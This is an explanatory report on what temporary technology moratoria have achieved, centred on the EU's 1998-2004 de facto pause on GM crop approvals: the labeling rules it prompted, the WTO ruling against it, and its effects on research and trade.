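# What Temporary National Moratoria on New Technologies Have Achieved

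## What is a temporary moratorium, and how can its results be judged?

A temporary moratorium is a government halt on developing, approving, selling or using a technology, intended to end on a set date or once some condition is met. Since the 1970s, governments have halted genetically modified (GM) crops, ride-hailing apps, civilian drones, new data centers, research on human fetuses and, in Italy, ChatGPT. Officials usually say they need time to study the technology or write rules for it. Some researchers and campaigners now want a similar pause for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day), and they often cite earlier halts as precedents.

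Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, compared twelve moratoria on subjects ranging from Antarctic territorial claims to GM crops. They place a moratorium midway between consent and prohibition. Its designers must decide its scope (which activities stop), its actors (who imposes the halt and who must obey it) and the conditions that end it. A moratorium can end after a set time, after an outside event, or through a procedure such as a majority vote at an annual meeting.

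The end of a moratorium is easiest to check when it is a fixed date. A draft bill in the files of President Clinton's Domestic Policy Council would have let a ban on human cloning expire after five years, with an expert report due six months before that. A moratorium can also last until a condition is met, which suits a risk whose timetable nobody knows. In 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission, a non-governmental panel, recommended a moratorium on large-scale solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) until there is enough research and adequate governance. Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023) defended leaving those standards vague, arguing that nobody could write them down in advance.

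If the condition for lifting a moratorium is vague, whoever judges whether it has been met can keep deciding that it has not. SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* gives the example of germ line gene therapy, the deliberate alteration of genes that children inherit, where the conditions were so demanding or undefined that the moratorium amounted to a ban. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US federal bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan writes that the word sometimes just means "a ban I don't want to call a ban."

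### Legal forms

The most visible form of moratorium is a law with an end date. In 2005, for example, Swiss voters added a five-year ban on farming GM crops to their constitution. Such a law binds everyone in the country and expires unless someone extends it.

In a de facto moratorium, officials stop granting approvals without a law that requires them to, as EU governments did with GM crops from the late 1990s until 2004. Because the halt is never announced, officials don't have to announce its end, and even its existence can be disputed. Herzog and Parson recount that the EU argued before the World Trade Organization that there had never been a moratorium, only prudent assessment. A de facto moratorium can also arise through neglect. US regulations barred federal funding for research on in vitro fertilization (IVF) unless an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. The board closed in 1980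 after its budget went to another commission, so the research could not receive federal funding.

A regulator can issue an emergency order more quickly than a legislature can pass a new law. Italy's data protection authority issued one against ChatGPT in March 2023, under a privacy law already in force. The agency that issues such an order can also withdraw it, so the company can negotiate with the agency. A court injunction leaves less room for negotiation because a judge applies existing law, often at a competitor's request. In December 2014, a Madrid judge ordered the ride-hailing company Uber to stop operating in Spain after a taxi association sued.

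The narrowest form of moratorium is a funding pause. In 1988 a US health official, Robert Windom, froze federal money for fetal tissue transplants until a panel answered ten questions. Privately funded work could continue.

Moratoria also differ in the stage at which they stop a technology, which affects whom they bind. A halt on development binds scientists, engineers and their funders, who may be few and easy to find, or may be able to work abroad. A halt on approval binds officials directly and applicants indirectly, and products that already have permission usually stay on the market. A halt on use binds sellers, operators and customers, some of whom already rely on the product and will object strongly. Development can continue during a halt on use. The Italian order, for example, did not stop OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from training new models in California. A "moratorium on state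 AI laws," by contrast, halts regulation rather than a technology.

### Five outcomes

A halt can lead to lasting rules, a concession, a lapse or a renewal. Displacement can accompany any of these.

| Outcome | What happens | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting rules | Authorities adopt binding rules on the technology during or because of the halt, and the rules outlive it | Rules still in force after the halt, with drafts or debates that connect them to it |
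| Concession | A company changes its product or practice to get the halt lifted, without any new law | A decision that lifts the halt and names the change, and a product that really did change |
| Lapse | The halt ends with neither new rules nor concessions | A passed end date or resumed approvals, and no new rule or company undertaking |
| Renewal | Authorities extend the halt past its original end, sometimes until it works as a permanent ban | Extension acts, or officials who keep refusing approvals after their own stated condition has come true |
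| Displacement | The activity moves to another country, another provider or an unlawful channel | A rise elsewhere that matches the fall at home in timing and kind, preferably among the same firms or people |

Dates alone do not establish that a halt produced lasting rules, because a ministry may have had a bill half written when the halt began. Better evidence is a change in the bill's content, or in how quickly it advanced, that the people involved attribute to the halt.

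A fall in activity at home isn't enough to show displacement either, since the activity may have stopped altogether. The evidence is much stronger when the same work continues under other sponsorship. After the US government stopped funding IVF research, private centers continued it with clinical fees and donations. Cook-Deegan quotes a congressional agency's 1988 finding that the moratorium had removed the government's most direct line of authority over such work.

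Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose, and whether any of the five outcomes counts as a success depends on that purpose. Some people want a halt so that experts can assess a risk and design controls, and for them a renewal may mean that the assessment failed or never took place. Others think the activity is wrong in itself, so they count every renewal as a success. A halt can also help negotiations by stopping each party from seizing an advantage while they talk. That kind of halt can be judged by whether the parties reach an agreement, though Herzog and Parson point out that a long halt can also calm a dispute without one.

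### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007) observed in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if legislators do nothing. That difference matters because passing any law is hard. Still, an end date alone is a poor guide to whether a law will last. In 2004 the US Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse, but two years later it renewed most of the expiring parts of the PATRIOT Act, the security law that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001.

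A statutory moratorium expires by default on its end date, so the technology's opponents must assemble a new majority to extend it. A de facto moratorium continues by default until the technology's supporters persuade officials to start signing approvals again. Other things equal, one would expect statutory moratoria to lapse more often, and de facto ones to continue more often without anyone deciding to extend them.

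*Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) describes a variant called a conditional sunset, in which a law expires unless it meets a condition fixed beforehand, such as a favorable evaluation. If a good result merely permits renewal, the law still lapses unless legislators vote to renew it, whereas if a good result renews the law automatically, it stays in force without a vote. A moratorium of the second kind would continue if the evaluation found serious harm from the technology, and end otherwise.

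People have long disagreed about whether end dates improve decisions. Alexander Hamilton defended the two-year limit on US military appropriations because it would force Congress to deliberate again in public, with the opposition ready to raise the alarm. Gersen thinks temporary laws have advantages when a risk is new and information is still arriving, but he grants that legislators may pass them more easily and review them less carefully at renewal. Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

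The evidence is mixed on whether time limits, or sunsets, make laws easier to pass. Underhill and Ayres report an analysis by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel of 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009, in which 13% of the time-limited bills passed, compared with 5% of the permanent ones. That gap could partly reflect the kind of bill that gets a time limit. In their own experiment, Underhill and Ayres randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read proposed laws with no sunset, a standard one or a conditional one. Sunsets did not raise support overall. They increased liberals' support for conservative laws but not conservatives' support for liberal ones. The laws concerned drug overdoses and Medicaid, the public health insurance program, so the result applies to technology bans only by analogy.

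Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, complained that there was little empirical work on temporary laws. A more recent study covers American states that set expiry dates for agencies or regulations. According to Quandt's summary in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, sunsets work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. Otherwise, the dates become symbolic.

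### Why the results are hard to judge

Suppose a country halts a technology, use of it falls, and five years later the country has a law governing it. Crediting the halt with either result requires knowing what would have happened without it (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe. The country might have passed the law anyway, just as neighboring countries passed similar laws without a halt.

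Public hostility makes this worse, because it often causes both the moratorium and the decline that follows. Voters who push a government to suspend a product may also refuse to buy it, and the same hostility may deter investors. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. A firm that leaves the market the year after a moratorium might have left anyway, but someone making a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute its departure entirely to the moratorium.

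The choice of cases also biases the evidence. For practical reasons, Herzog and Parson studied only moratoria that had attracted significant debate and had an adequate literature, and they found no earlier study that drew on more than two cases. Moratoria that expire quietly after six months leave few articles behind, so long and bitter ones dominate. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by Matthijs Maas on technologies that states delayed or gave up, describes a related problem. Unbuilt technologies get little attention, and people later assume that they were never viable. Maas concludes that observers underestimate how often restraint happens. The bias could make temporary moratoria look better or worse than they are, since the forgotten ones probably include smooth successes as well as pointless delays.

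Halts should be classified as temporary or permanent by what officials said and wrote when they began. Commentators sometimes call a ban temporary because a later government repealed it, even though it was imposed with no end in view. Counting such bans while leaving out those still in force makes temporary halts seem to end reliably, because only the bans that ended are included. Classifying halts by the original record also requires care. Cook-Deegan notes that Congress's limits on funding embryo and fetal research were temporary only because the laws that carried them ran for limited terms, while the intent was permanent. Just Security observes that people tend to describe moratoria afterwards as stricter than they were, citing a 2010 decision on geoengineering under the UN biodiversity treaty that only invited governments to consider guidance.

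### Difference-in-differences

One common way to estimate the counterfactual is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. In a hypothetical example, two neighboring countries license field trials of a new crop, and Country A halts new licenses for a time while Country B does not.

| | Trials in the year before | Trials in the year after | Change |
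|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (halt) | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| Country B (no halt) | 80 | 60 | −20 |

A before-and-after comparison would charge the halt with all 60 lost trials in A. But B lost 20 without any halt, perhaps because crop prices fell. The method takes B's change as the change that A would have seen anyway:

(40 − 100) − (60 − 80) = −60 + 20 = −40

So the estimate is that the halt cost A 40 trials, and A's unseen counterfactual is 80.

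The estimate is right only if trial numbers in A and B would have moved in parallel without the halt. If hostility in A was already driving researchers away, and would have cut the number to 60 anyway, the estimate is twice the true effect of −20. Figures for several earlier years help test this assumption, because B is a poor comparison if the two countries' numbers were already diverging. The result also depends on whether the changes are compared in absolute numbers or percentages. B's fall was 25%, and an equal percentage fall in A would have left 75 trials, which makes the effect −35.

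Displacement also distorts the result, though less obviously. Suppose 10 of B's 60 trials had moved there from A because of the halt. Without them, B would have fallen to 50, a change of −30, and the effect of the halt on A would be −30. The simple calculation gives −40 because it counts those 10 trials twice, once in A's decline and again in B's smaller decline. A neighboring country is the natural comparison but also the most likely destination for displaced trials, so an analyst may need a second comparison country farther away.

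A comparison is also more reliable when it covers many cases. The study behind Quandt's summary, described in the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, applied difference-in-differences to American states from 1963 to 2022, a period in which states adopted sunset laws at different times. The institute employs Quandt and campaigns for such laws. National technology moratoria seldom provide data from so many places over so long a period. When the comparison has only one country on each side, a single unusual harvest can outweigh the moratorium's effect.

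## Did the EU's pause on GM crops lead to lasting rules?

The EU approved no new GM crops for farming or import between October 1998 and May 2004. During this pause it rewrote its laws on GM crops and food, and those laws still apply in 2026. It is less clear that the pause produced them, because the EU had begun work on one of the main laws before the pause started. It is also unclear whether the pause ever fully ended, since European farmers still plant very few GM crops.

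### How approvals stopped without a law

Under Directive 90/220, a 1990 law on releasing GM organisms into the environment, companies needed approval before they could sell a GM crop in the EU. USTR's *European Communities* (2004), a legal brief against the EU from the Office of the US Trade Representative, sets out the procedure:

1. The company applied to the authorities of one member state, who assessed the risks.
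2. If they were in favor, the European Commission (the EU's executive) sent their assessment to the other member states. If nobody objected, the first country gave its consent and the product could go on sale.
3. If a country did object, the Commission asked a scientific committee for its opinion and then put a draft decision to a regulatory committee of national officials.
4. The officials could approve the draft by a qualified majority, which meant 62 of 87 votes, with more votes for larger countries. If they didn't, the Commission had to refer the draft to the Council, where national ministers voted under the same rule.
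5. If the Council did not act within three months, the Commission adopted the decision itself.
6. The country that had received the application gave its written consent.

Five countries (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) came to oppose any new approval. They had 30 votes and the other ten countries could cast only 57, so no application could win the required majority. The Commission was supposed to decide whenever the Council couldn't, so this should only have delayed approvals. The pause held because the Commission stopped forwarding applications.

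Spain backed two of Monsanto's GM cotton plants, and in July 1998 the EU's scientific committee found no evidence that either was likely to cause harm. The regulatory committee rejected them in February 1999. The Commission should then have referred them to the Council, but it never did. It also never put seven other crops to the regulatory committee, although their scientific opinions were equally favorable. Nine more applications never left the national authorities. France withheld its written consent for two kinds of oilseed rape that the Commission had already approved in 1997.

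The brief is one side's case, but Wüger (2006), in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, gives a similar account from outside the dispute. National governments kept asking applicants for more information, and some withheld their final consent. Even the EU conceded there had been delays. A Commission fact sheet, reprinted as Times Higher Education's *Question and Answers on the regulation of GMOs in the EU*, reports 18 approvals between October 1991 and October 1998, and none after that.

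### The ministers' condition for ending it

Environment ministers made the pause public at a meeting in Luxembourg on June 24 and 25, 1999, eight months after the last approval. eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999) reproduces the two statements they issued. In the first, five countries asked the Commission for full draft rules on the labeling and traceability of GM organisms and products derived from them. Traceability means businesses keep records so that officials can follow a product back through the supply chain. The five said they would act to suspend new approvals until the EU adopted such rules. They also wanted tighter risk assessment and monitoring, and spoke of restoring public and market confidence.

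This condition was fairly clear because anyone can check whether the EU has adopted a labeling law, though it is harder to tell when the public has become confident.

Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden issued the second statement. It sounded milder because they did not announce a suspension, but they intended to approve nothing "until it is demonstrated that there is no adverse effect" on health or the environment. Taken literally, that condition is harder to meet than a demand for labeling rules, because no study can rule out every possible harm. Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither statement.

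Nobody adopted a formal moratorium, and people close to the Council said the law did not allow one, according to edie's *EU*, an environmental news story about the meeting. They expected approvals to resume in about two years, once a new directive came into force, but approvals did not resume for almost five years.

Some of the Commission officials responsible were openly unhappy with the moratorium. Margot Wallström, the environment commissioner, called it "illegal and not justified" in July 2000, according to the American brief. In October 2001 she said there was no other EU law under which "we just simply decline to take a decision."

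### What the EU adopted

| Measure | In operation from | What changed | Before the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 2001/18, replacing Directive 90/220 | October 2002 | A more detailed environmental risk assessment, a ten-year limit on first approvals, and compulsory scientific consultation | The Commission had already proposed it |
| European Food Safety Authority | 2002 | A central EU body now assesses the risks of GM food and feed, a job that had started with national authorities | No proposal yet |
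| Regulation 1829/2003 on GM food and feed | April 2004 | Labels on all food and feed made from GM crops, even refined oil | No proposal yet, though a 1997 law covered GM food |
| Regulation 1830/2003 on labeling and traceability | April 2004 | Businesses must keep and pass on records at each stage of the supply chain | No proposal yet |

The EU began to revise Directive 90/220 before the pause, so the pause cannot explain why the revision began. The Commission's proposal, which EU Monitor reproduces, cites a review that the Commission completed in December 1996. CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy* reports that by the summer of 1999 the revision had been under way for more than a year and a half. In December 1998, ministers agreed to start applying parts of it before it became law.

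Most of the directive's substance was also settled by the time the five countries issued their statement. At the same Luxembourg meeting, the Council reached political agreement on a text with the ten-year limit, a commitment to precaution, and traceability for each GM organism. The following month, the British minister Michael Meacher told Parliament that the new risk assessments would have to consider indirect and delayed effects as well as direct and immediate ones (Hansard, 1999). Two of the five, France and Italy, abstained on the text, as did Ireland. So the five suspended approvals even though a stricter directive was within reach, because they wanted more than it offered.

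The European Food Safety Authority is also weak evidence that the pause led to lasting rules, since it would very probably exist even if GM crops had never been developed. The EU founded it under a general food law, after mad cow disease and other food scares had damaged trust in national regulators.

### Did the pause cause the labeling rules?

The evidence that the pause led to the two regulations of 2003 is much stronger, because the people who drafted and negotiated them linked them to the pause at the time. The five countries asked for rules on labeling and traceability in June 1999, and the Commission proposed them in July 2001. In a press release quoted in the American brief, the Commission said that the new laws would "contribute towards the lifting of the de facto moratorium." Two years later the Council's secretariat wrote that they might lead to the moratorium's end.

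Still, public hostility to GM food was a cause of both the pause and the rules. The seven countries that had not announced a suspension also asked the Commission for labeling and traceability rules "as a matter of urgency." Together with the five that had, they held 69 votes, seven more than a qualified majority required. In June 1999 these countries therefore had enough votes to pass such a law, and they might have done so without delaying any applications.

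The pause probably mattered most through its effect on the Commission, which alone could propose a law. The Commission wanted approvals to start again and had reason to think that strict labeling rules would help. Without a pause, it could have taken longer or proposed something weaker, perhaps leaving out oils and syrups in which no modified DNA remains. The pause most likely led to earlier and stronger labeling rules. Nobody can measure how much earlier, because we can't observe what the EU would have done without the pause.

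The five countries had not made any binding promises, either. In July 2003, as ministers were approving the traceability law, the French agriculture minister, Hervé Gaymard, reportedly said that further conditions had to be met first. Italian officials said they had made no decision.

### How approvals resumed

The two regulations took effect on April 18, 2004. Eight days later, ministers considered a GM sweet corn called Bt11, which produces its own insecticide. Its developer had applied for approval in the Netherlands in February 1999, and both Dutch and EU scientists had judged it to be as safe as ordinary sweet corn.

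*Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004), a Commission announcement reprinted by Times Higher Education, lists how each country voted. Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and the UK voted for. Denmark, Greece, France, Luxembourg, Austria and Portugal voted against, and Belgium, Germany and Spain abstained. Under the weights then in use, there were 35 votes for, far short of the 62 needed, with 29 against and 23 abstentions.

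Thus four of the five countries that had demanded labeling rules voted no even after the rules were in place, and only Italy voted yes. The four may have had particular doubts about Bt11, since French experts had raised questions about the toxicity studies. But if the missing rules had been the real obstacle, more than one of the five would probably have changed sides.

The Commission approved the corn on May 19, 2004, using its power to decide after a deadlock, which it had not used in 1999. Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* (2004) explained that the Commission considered the pause legally indefensible and believed the rules that governments had asked for were complete. David Byrne, the health commissioner, argued that safety was no longer the issue and that labels would let shoppers choose. The new laws had given the Commission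 a good argument for overriding the governments but had persuaded few of them.

The United States, Canada and Argentina also put pressure on the EU to end the pause by filing a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. When the Commission agreed in January 2004 to put Bt11 to the Council, it stressed its international obligations, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission Pushes for GMO Green Light* (2004). The complaint may well have brought the end of the pause forward, but it can't explain the labeling proposals, which predated it by almost two years.

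The approval covered only imports of canned and fresh sweet corn, and the EU had allowed imports of Bt11 grain since 1998. A separate application to grow Bt11 in Europe was still pending.

### The WTO ruling

The WTO panel published its findings in September 2006. According to the summary in WTO (2006), it found that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. The complainants had said the moratorium began in October 1998. The panel held that the moratorium had caused "undue delay," which the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health forbids, and it found such delay for 24 of the 27 products at issue. It also ruled against six member states' bans on crops the EU had already approved, because none of the bans was based on a proper risk assessment.

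The EU denied that there had been a moratorium, although its own commissioners had complained about one for years. It also argued that the delays had legitimate reasons, including requests for more data and the drafting of new laws, and that the case was moot if the moratorium had ended. The panel ruled anyway. According to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, the panel thought such a murky practice could return, so it told the EU to correct the moratorium "if, and to the extent that" it still existed.

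The panel did not decide whether GM crops are safe or whether the EU may require approval before anyone sells them. It also declined to rule on whether the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act before science has settled a risk, is a general principle of international law. Because it treated the moratorium as a decision about procedure, it did not have to judge whether the moratorium had a scientific basis. ASIL's account suggests that the panel could have classified the moratorium differently and addressed that question. In *European Communities*, Howse and Horn criticize the panel for refusing to consider the Biosafety Protocol, a treaty on trade in living GM organisms, when it interpreted WTO law.

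The ruling went against a government that kept an approval system in law but did not let applications reach a decision. It therefore has little bearing on a government that openly suspends approvals, gives scientific reasons and sets an end date.

The Commission called the WTO's ruling obsolete. A spokesman said that the situation in the EU was now "fundamentally different," according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium*. By then the EU had decided on ten GM products since the case began. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, but the United States did not. According to USTR, American diplomats told the WTO in April 2026 that the EU's procedures still caused undue delays and that the Commission had authorized only two products so far that year. In EEAS's *Dispute Settlement Body meeting, 25 April 2025* (2025), the EU maintains that the WTO's recommendations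 do not cover its approval system.

### Imports resumed, but farming hardly did

The pause did end for imports. The EU reported in WTO (2010) that it had authorized 34 GM organisms between August 2003 and December 2010. That is between four and five a year, compared with two or three a year before the pause. The two counts cover slightly different kinds of approval, but the higher rate is good evidence that the halt on imports didn't simply continue under another name.

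The system remained slow, and governments still did not vote for the products. Wüger found in 2006 that every approval since 2003 had come from the Commission after the Council failed to reach a majority. The American biotechnology industry's trade association complained that 70 products were waiting, up from 40 a year earlier (BIO 2009). The association had an interest in emphasizing the backlog, which may also have grown because companies were submitting more applications. But the system worked only in the narrow sense that the Commission could override divided governments each time. The stricter rules had not restored the confidence that ministers spoke of in 1999.

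Between the end of the pause and 2015, the Commission approved only one GM crop for cultivation, a potato with modified starch. The application dated from 1996 and was among those held up during the pause. The Commission approved it in 2010, but an EU court annulled the approval in 2013.

In July 2010 the Commission proposed to get around the deadlock by letting each country decide for itself. Council of the EU's *Environment Council, 12 June 2014* (2014) reports that ministers reached political agreement on the plan in June 2014, and it became law in 2015. A government can now ban the cultivation of an EU-approved GM crop on its own territory, and it can give reasons other than health and the environment, such as social and economic effects. Earlier national bans had required new evidence of risk, which several governments had struggled to provide. By October 2015, more than half of the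 EU's 28 countries had used the law to keep GM crops out of all or part of their territory.

For cultivation, the outcome looks much more like a renewal of the pause than an end to it. Governments first held crops back by blocking votes, and since 2015 they have been able to do so through lawful national bans with no expiry date. No wave of approvals for cultivation followed, even though a government that can ban a crop at home has, in principle, less reason to block it for everyone else.

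### The 2026 regulation

By then breeders had new methods, such as gene editing, that change a plant's DNA at a chosen spot. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with the new methods of mutagenesis fell under the 2001 directive, which lawmakers had written before those methods were in use. A Commission study concluded in 2021 that the existing laws did not suit some of these plants. For instance, laboratories cannot always distinguish an edited plant from one with a natural mutation, which makes a traceability law difficult to enforce.

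The EU adopted a separate regulation on June 17, 2026. European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants whose breeders have edited the plant's own DNA or inserted genetic material from plants with which it could be crossed. It divides them into two categories:

- Category 1 contains plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, judged by limits on the size and number of the genetic changes. Once officials have verified this, the plants are exempt from GM law. Seed bags must still carry a label, and organic farmers may not use them.
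- Category 2 contains all the other plants under the regulation. They still need a risk assessment, an authorization, labels and traceability, although the Commission will adapt some of the requirements. Member states can still ban their cultivation.

An edited plant that tolerates herbicides or makes a known insecticide goes into category 2, however small the change. Most of the crops that the EU held up after 1998 had one of those traits.

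Transgenic crops, which carry genes from species they could not be crossed with, remain under the laws of 2001 and 2003. In the preamble to the new regulation, lawmakers found "no indication" that the requirements for these crops need changing at present. They had reopened the subject after more than two decades and deliberately left the core in place, which is good evidence that the rules adopted during the pause have lasted. But the rules' durability also held back breeders of edited plants, who will have waited ten years from the court's ruling to the start of the new regime.

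The regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, and applies from July 17, 2028. Before then, officials have to spell out how a breeder proves that a plant belongs in category 1, according to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*. Until the regulation applies, a wheat plant with one edited gene needs the same kind of approval in the EU as a crop with a gene from a bacterium.

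## Did the EU pause move GM research and trade abroad?

Companies and institutes tested far fewer GM crops in EU fields during the pause, and many canceled research projects. There is much less evidence that this research moved abroad. American exporters appear to have lost most of their maize sales to Europe, but the EU still allowed imports of GM soybeans for animal feed because it had approved them before the pause.

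The pause blocked approvals to sell GM crops but did not ban testing them. However, companies run field trials mainly to collect the data they need for an application to sell, so they have little reason to pay for trials if they expect no approval.

### The fall in field trials

Anyone who wants to grow an experimental GM crop outdoors in the EU must first notify the national authorities, who send a summary to the European Commission. Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, reviewed the summaries of all 1,687 notifications from 1991 to 2001. The annual number fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, to 61.

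Press reports often gave a bigger fall. The figure of "about 80 per cent" comes from *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU*, a press release on CORDIS from the Fraunhofer Institute, which worked on the underlying study and apparently rounded up. The figure of 87% comes from a Nature Biotechnology news story, reposted by GMWatch as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003), which compared 254 notifications in 1998 with an estimated 33 in 2002. That estimate was too low. A later review, the European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide*, gives 56 for 2002, a fall of 78%.

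Notifications are an imperfect measure of trials. Lheureux and Menrad had to assume that applicants carried out every trial they announced. The average notification also covered 2.6 years, so some trials announced in 1998 were still running in 2000. The number of trials under way must therefore have fallen more slowly than the number of new trials.

The EU and US trial totals are not directly comparable because American companies must file again every year, so a three-year trial can count once in the EU and three times in the United States. The trends are easier to compare. American filings stayed near their peak from 1998 to 2002, with 1,141 in 2002, so the European fall did not reflect a worldwide loss of interest. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of the pause from that of public hostility to GM food, which was growing in Europe at the same time.

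### Canceled projects

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, ran the study from which most of these figures come. It included a survey of organizations doing research on GM crops and food, which asked whether they had canceled any GM projects in the previous four years. Menrad (2004), in *The regulatory regime and its impact on innovation activities in agro-food biotechnology*, gives the results:

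| Type of organization | Respondents | Had canceled a GM project |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 28 | 67.5% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 33 | 54.5% |
| University institutes | 44 | 25.0% |
| Public research institutes | 37 | 21.6% |
| All, including others | 165 | 38.8% |

The respondents mainly cited regulation, including the unclear legal situation and demanding safety tests, and an uncertain market, because consumers did not want GM products. Between 16% and 21% of all respondents marked these reasons, according to Menrad. Universities and public institutes tended to mention a lack of funding and doubts about whether a project would work. Joyce Tait, who directed a research center on genomics and innovation at Edinburgh University, thought politics had also affected public funding, because the Commission was reluctant to propose research programs that the European Parliament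 might reject.

The survey is decent evidence that companies cut back, but it doesn't measure how much. An organization that dropped one project out of fifty counts the same as one that dropped everything, and large companies have more projects to drop. Research organizations also cancel projects in normal times, and there is no comparable figure for the years before the pause or for American companies. Companies that wanted approvals also had an interest in blaming the law.

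Some coverage overstated the decline. Bionity's *Dramatic fall in EU genetically modified organism research, says report*, which included the reaction of the industry association EuropaBio, presented the 76% fall in field trial notifications as a fall in plant biotechnology research. Laboratory work declined less. Menrad found that companies, universities and institutes still had a broad range of GM projects under way.

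### Papers and patents

Menrad also cites an analysis that compared scientific papers from 1995 and 1996 with those from 1999 and 2000. Plant biotechnology was the only branch of biotechnology to lose ground in the EU over that period. Most of the period came before the ministers' statements of June 1999, and papers usually appear some time after the research, so the pause can explain little of the decline. Menrad attributes the decline more broadly to a legal situation that had become unclear in those years.

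The patent evidence has a similar problem. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, compared the growth of plant biotechnology patent filings in the United States and the 28 countries then in the EU. The gap widened from 1995, three years before the last approval. WIPO dates the moratorium to the mid-1990s, so the widening appears to coincide with the pause. Even so, WIPO cautions that without further research it is "difficult to say conclusively" whether the moratorium was responsible.

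American companies were bringing their first GM crops to market in the mid-1990s, and that alone could have encouraged more patent filings in the United States. The EU's pause may have later widened the gap with Europe. WIPO notes that since 1998 European filings in this field have grown more slowly than filings in the field as a whole.

### Did the research move?

The survey figures count cancellations, so they are not evidence that work moved abroad. Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology contribute to biotech*, an account of the same study, states that large companies had relocated research and field trials outside the EU, but much of the discussion of relocation at the time was forecasting. In a London news report that the New Zealand Herald reprinted, Menrad warned that companies would become more likely to leave the longer the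 moratorium lasted. Lheureux and Menrad wrote that young scientists "might move away" to the United States, but gave no count of those who had.

Two corporate moves are well documented. In 2004 the Anglo-Swiss company Syngenta decided to move GM research from Jealott's Hill in England to North Carolina, with the loss of about 130 jobs. Davies reports in *Syngenta plans to transfer GM research to the US* that about two-thirds of the company's biotechnology research was already there. A spokesman denied that British hostility or the difficulty of running field trials was a significant reason. He said the company wanted its research and registration staff together in its strongest market, North America. That explanation does not rule out the pause as a contributing cause, because one reason North America was the stronger market was that Europe had approved no new GM crops for years.

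Even then, British scientists disagreed about the damage. A geneticist at the John Innes Centre, a plant research institute, said in Times Higher Education's *Last biotech moves GM research to US* that applied research might have become difficult in Britain but fundamental research was still strong.

The German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science division from Limburgerhof to Raleigh, North Carolina, in 2012. It planned to cut the division's staff at Limburgerhof from 157 to 11, according to eFeedLink (2012), and to close sites in Gatersleben, Germany, and Svalöv, Sweden. A board member, Stefan Marcinowski, blamed a "lack of acceptance" among consumers, farmers and politicians (Deutsche Welle, *Giving in?*, 2012). BASF also gave up selling its starch potato in Europe after spending 13 years getting it approved.

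The move came eight years after the pause ended, so the pause can only be a distant cause, though it did account for several of those 13 years. BASF also kept some of its research in Europe. The division's president said that it was not leaving Europe completely, according to ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012). A year later the company still had three research sites in Europe and two in North America, and employed about 145 people around Ghent in Belgium (BASF 2013). Some of the European work was later cut rather than moved to America. In February 2016 BASF decided to cut about half of its 700 research jobs in plant biotechnology, including 180 in Europe and 140 in North America. BASF (2016) explained that it was dropping projects with very high technical hurdles.

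### Exports to Europe

The pause affected trade because farmers abroad kept adopting new GM varieties that the EU had not approved. Grain from many farms is mixed on its way to port, so an American exporter could not easily promise that a shipload of maize contained no unapproved varieties.

*Trade Impact of European Measures on GMOs Condemned by the WTO Panel* (Disdier and Fontagné, 2009) estimates how much the EU's restrictions reduced exports to the EU from the United States, Canada and Argentina. It covers maize, oilseed rape, cotton seed and maize-based feed from 1994 to 2005. The study uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the distance between them, and measures how far exports fell below the prediction once the restrictions applied. The model accounts for year-to-year changes in each exporting and importing country, so it works much like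 a large difference-in-differences analysis.

The estimated annual loss to American exporters was $380 million for maize grain and $472 million for maize seed. Including the other products and some national bans, the estimated American total was $1.97 billion a year, about a quarter of US exports of these products to all countries. Canada lost an estimated $350 million and Argentina $52 million.

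These estimates are quite uncertain. For maize grain, the result implies that American sales to the EU, which were about $13 million a year, would have been 31 times larger without the restrictions. A small change in the model's coefficient would change that multiplier a lot, and the published standard error suggests the loss could plausibly be anywhere from $170 million to $830 million. The figures also don't isolate the effect of the pause, because the model combines it with delays to particular products, and the dollar amounts are averages for 2003 to 2005, when approvals had partly resumed.

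Disdier and Fontagné argue that they have separated the effect of the restrictions from the effect of consumers' rejection of GM food. The first GM shipments reached Europe in 1996, before the restrictions, so any rejection should already show in that year's data. But if consumers became more hostile after 1996, the estimated effect of the restrictions would include some of the effect of that added hostility.

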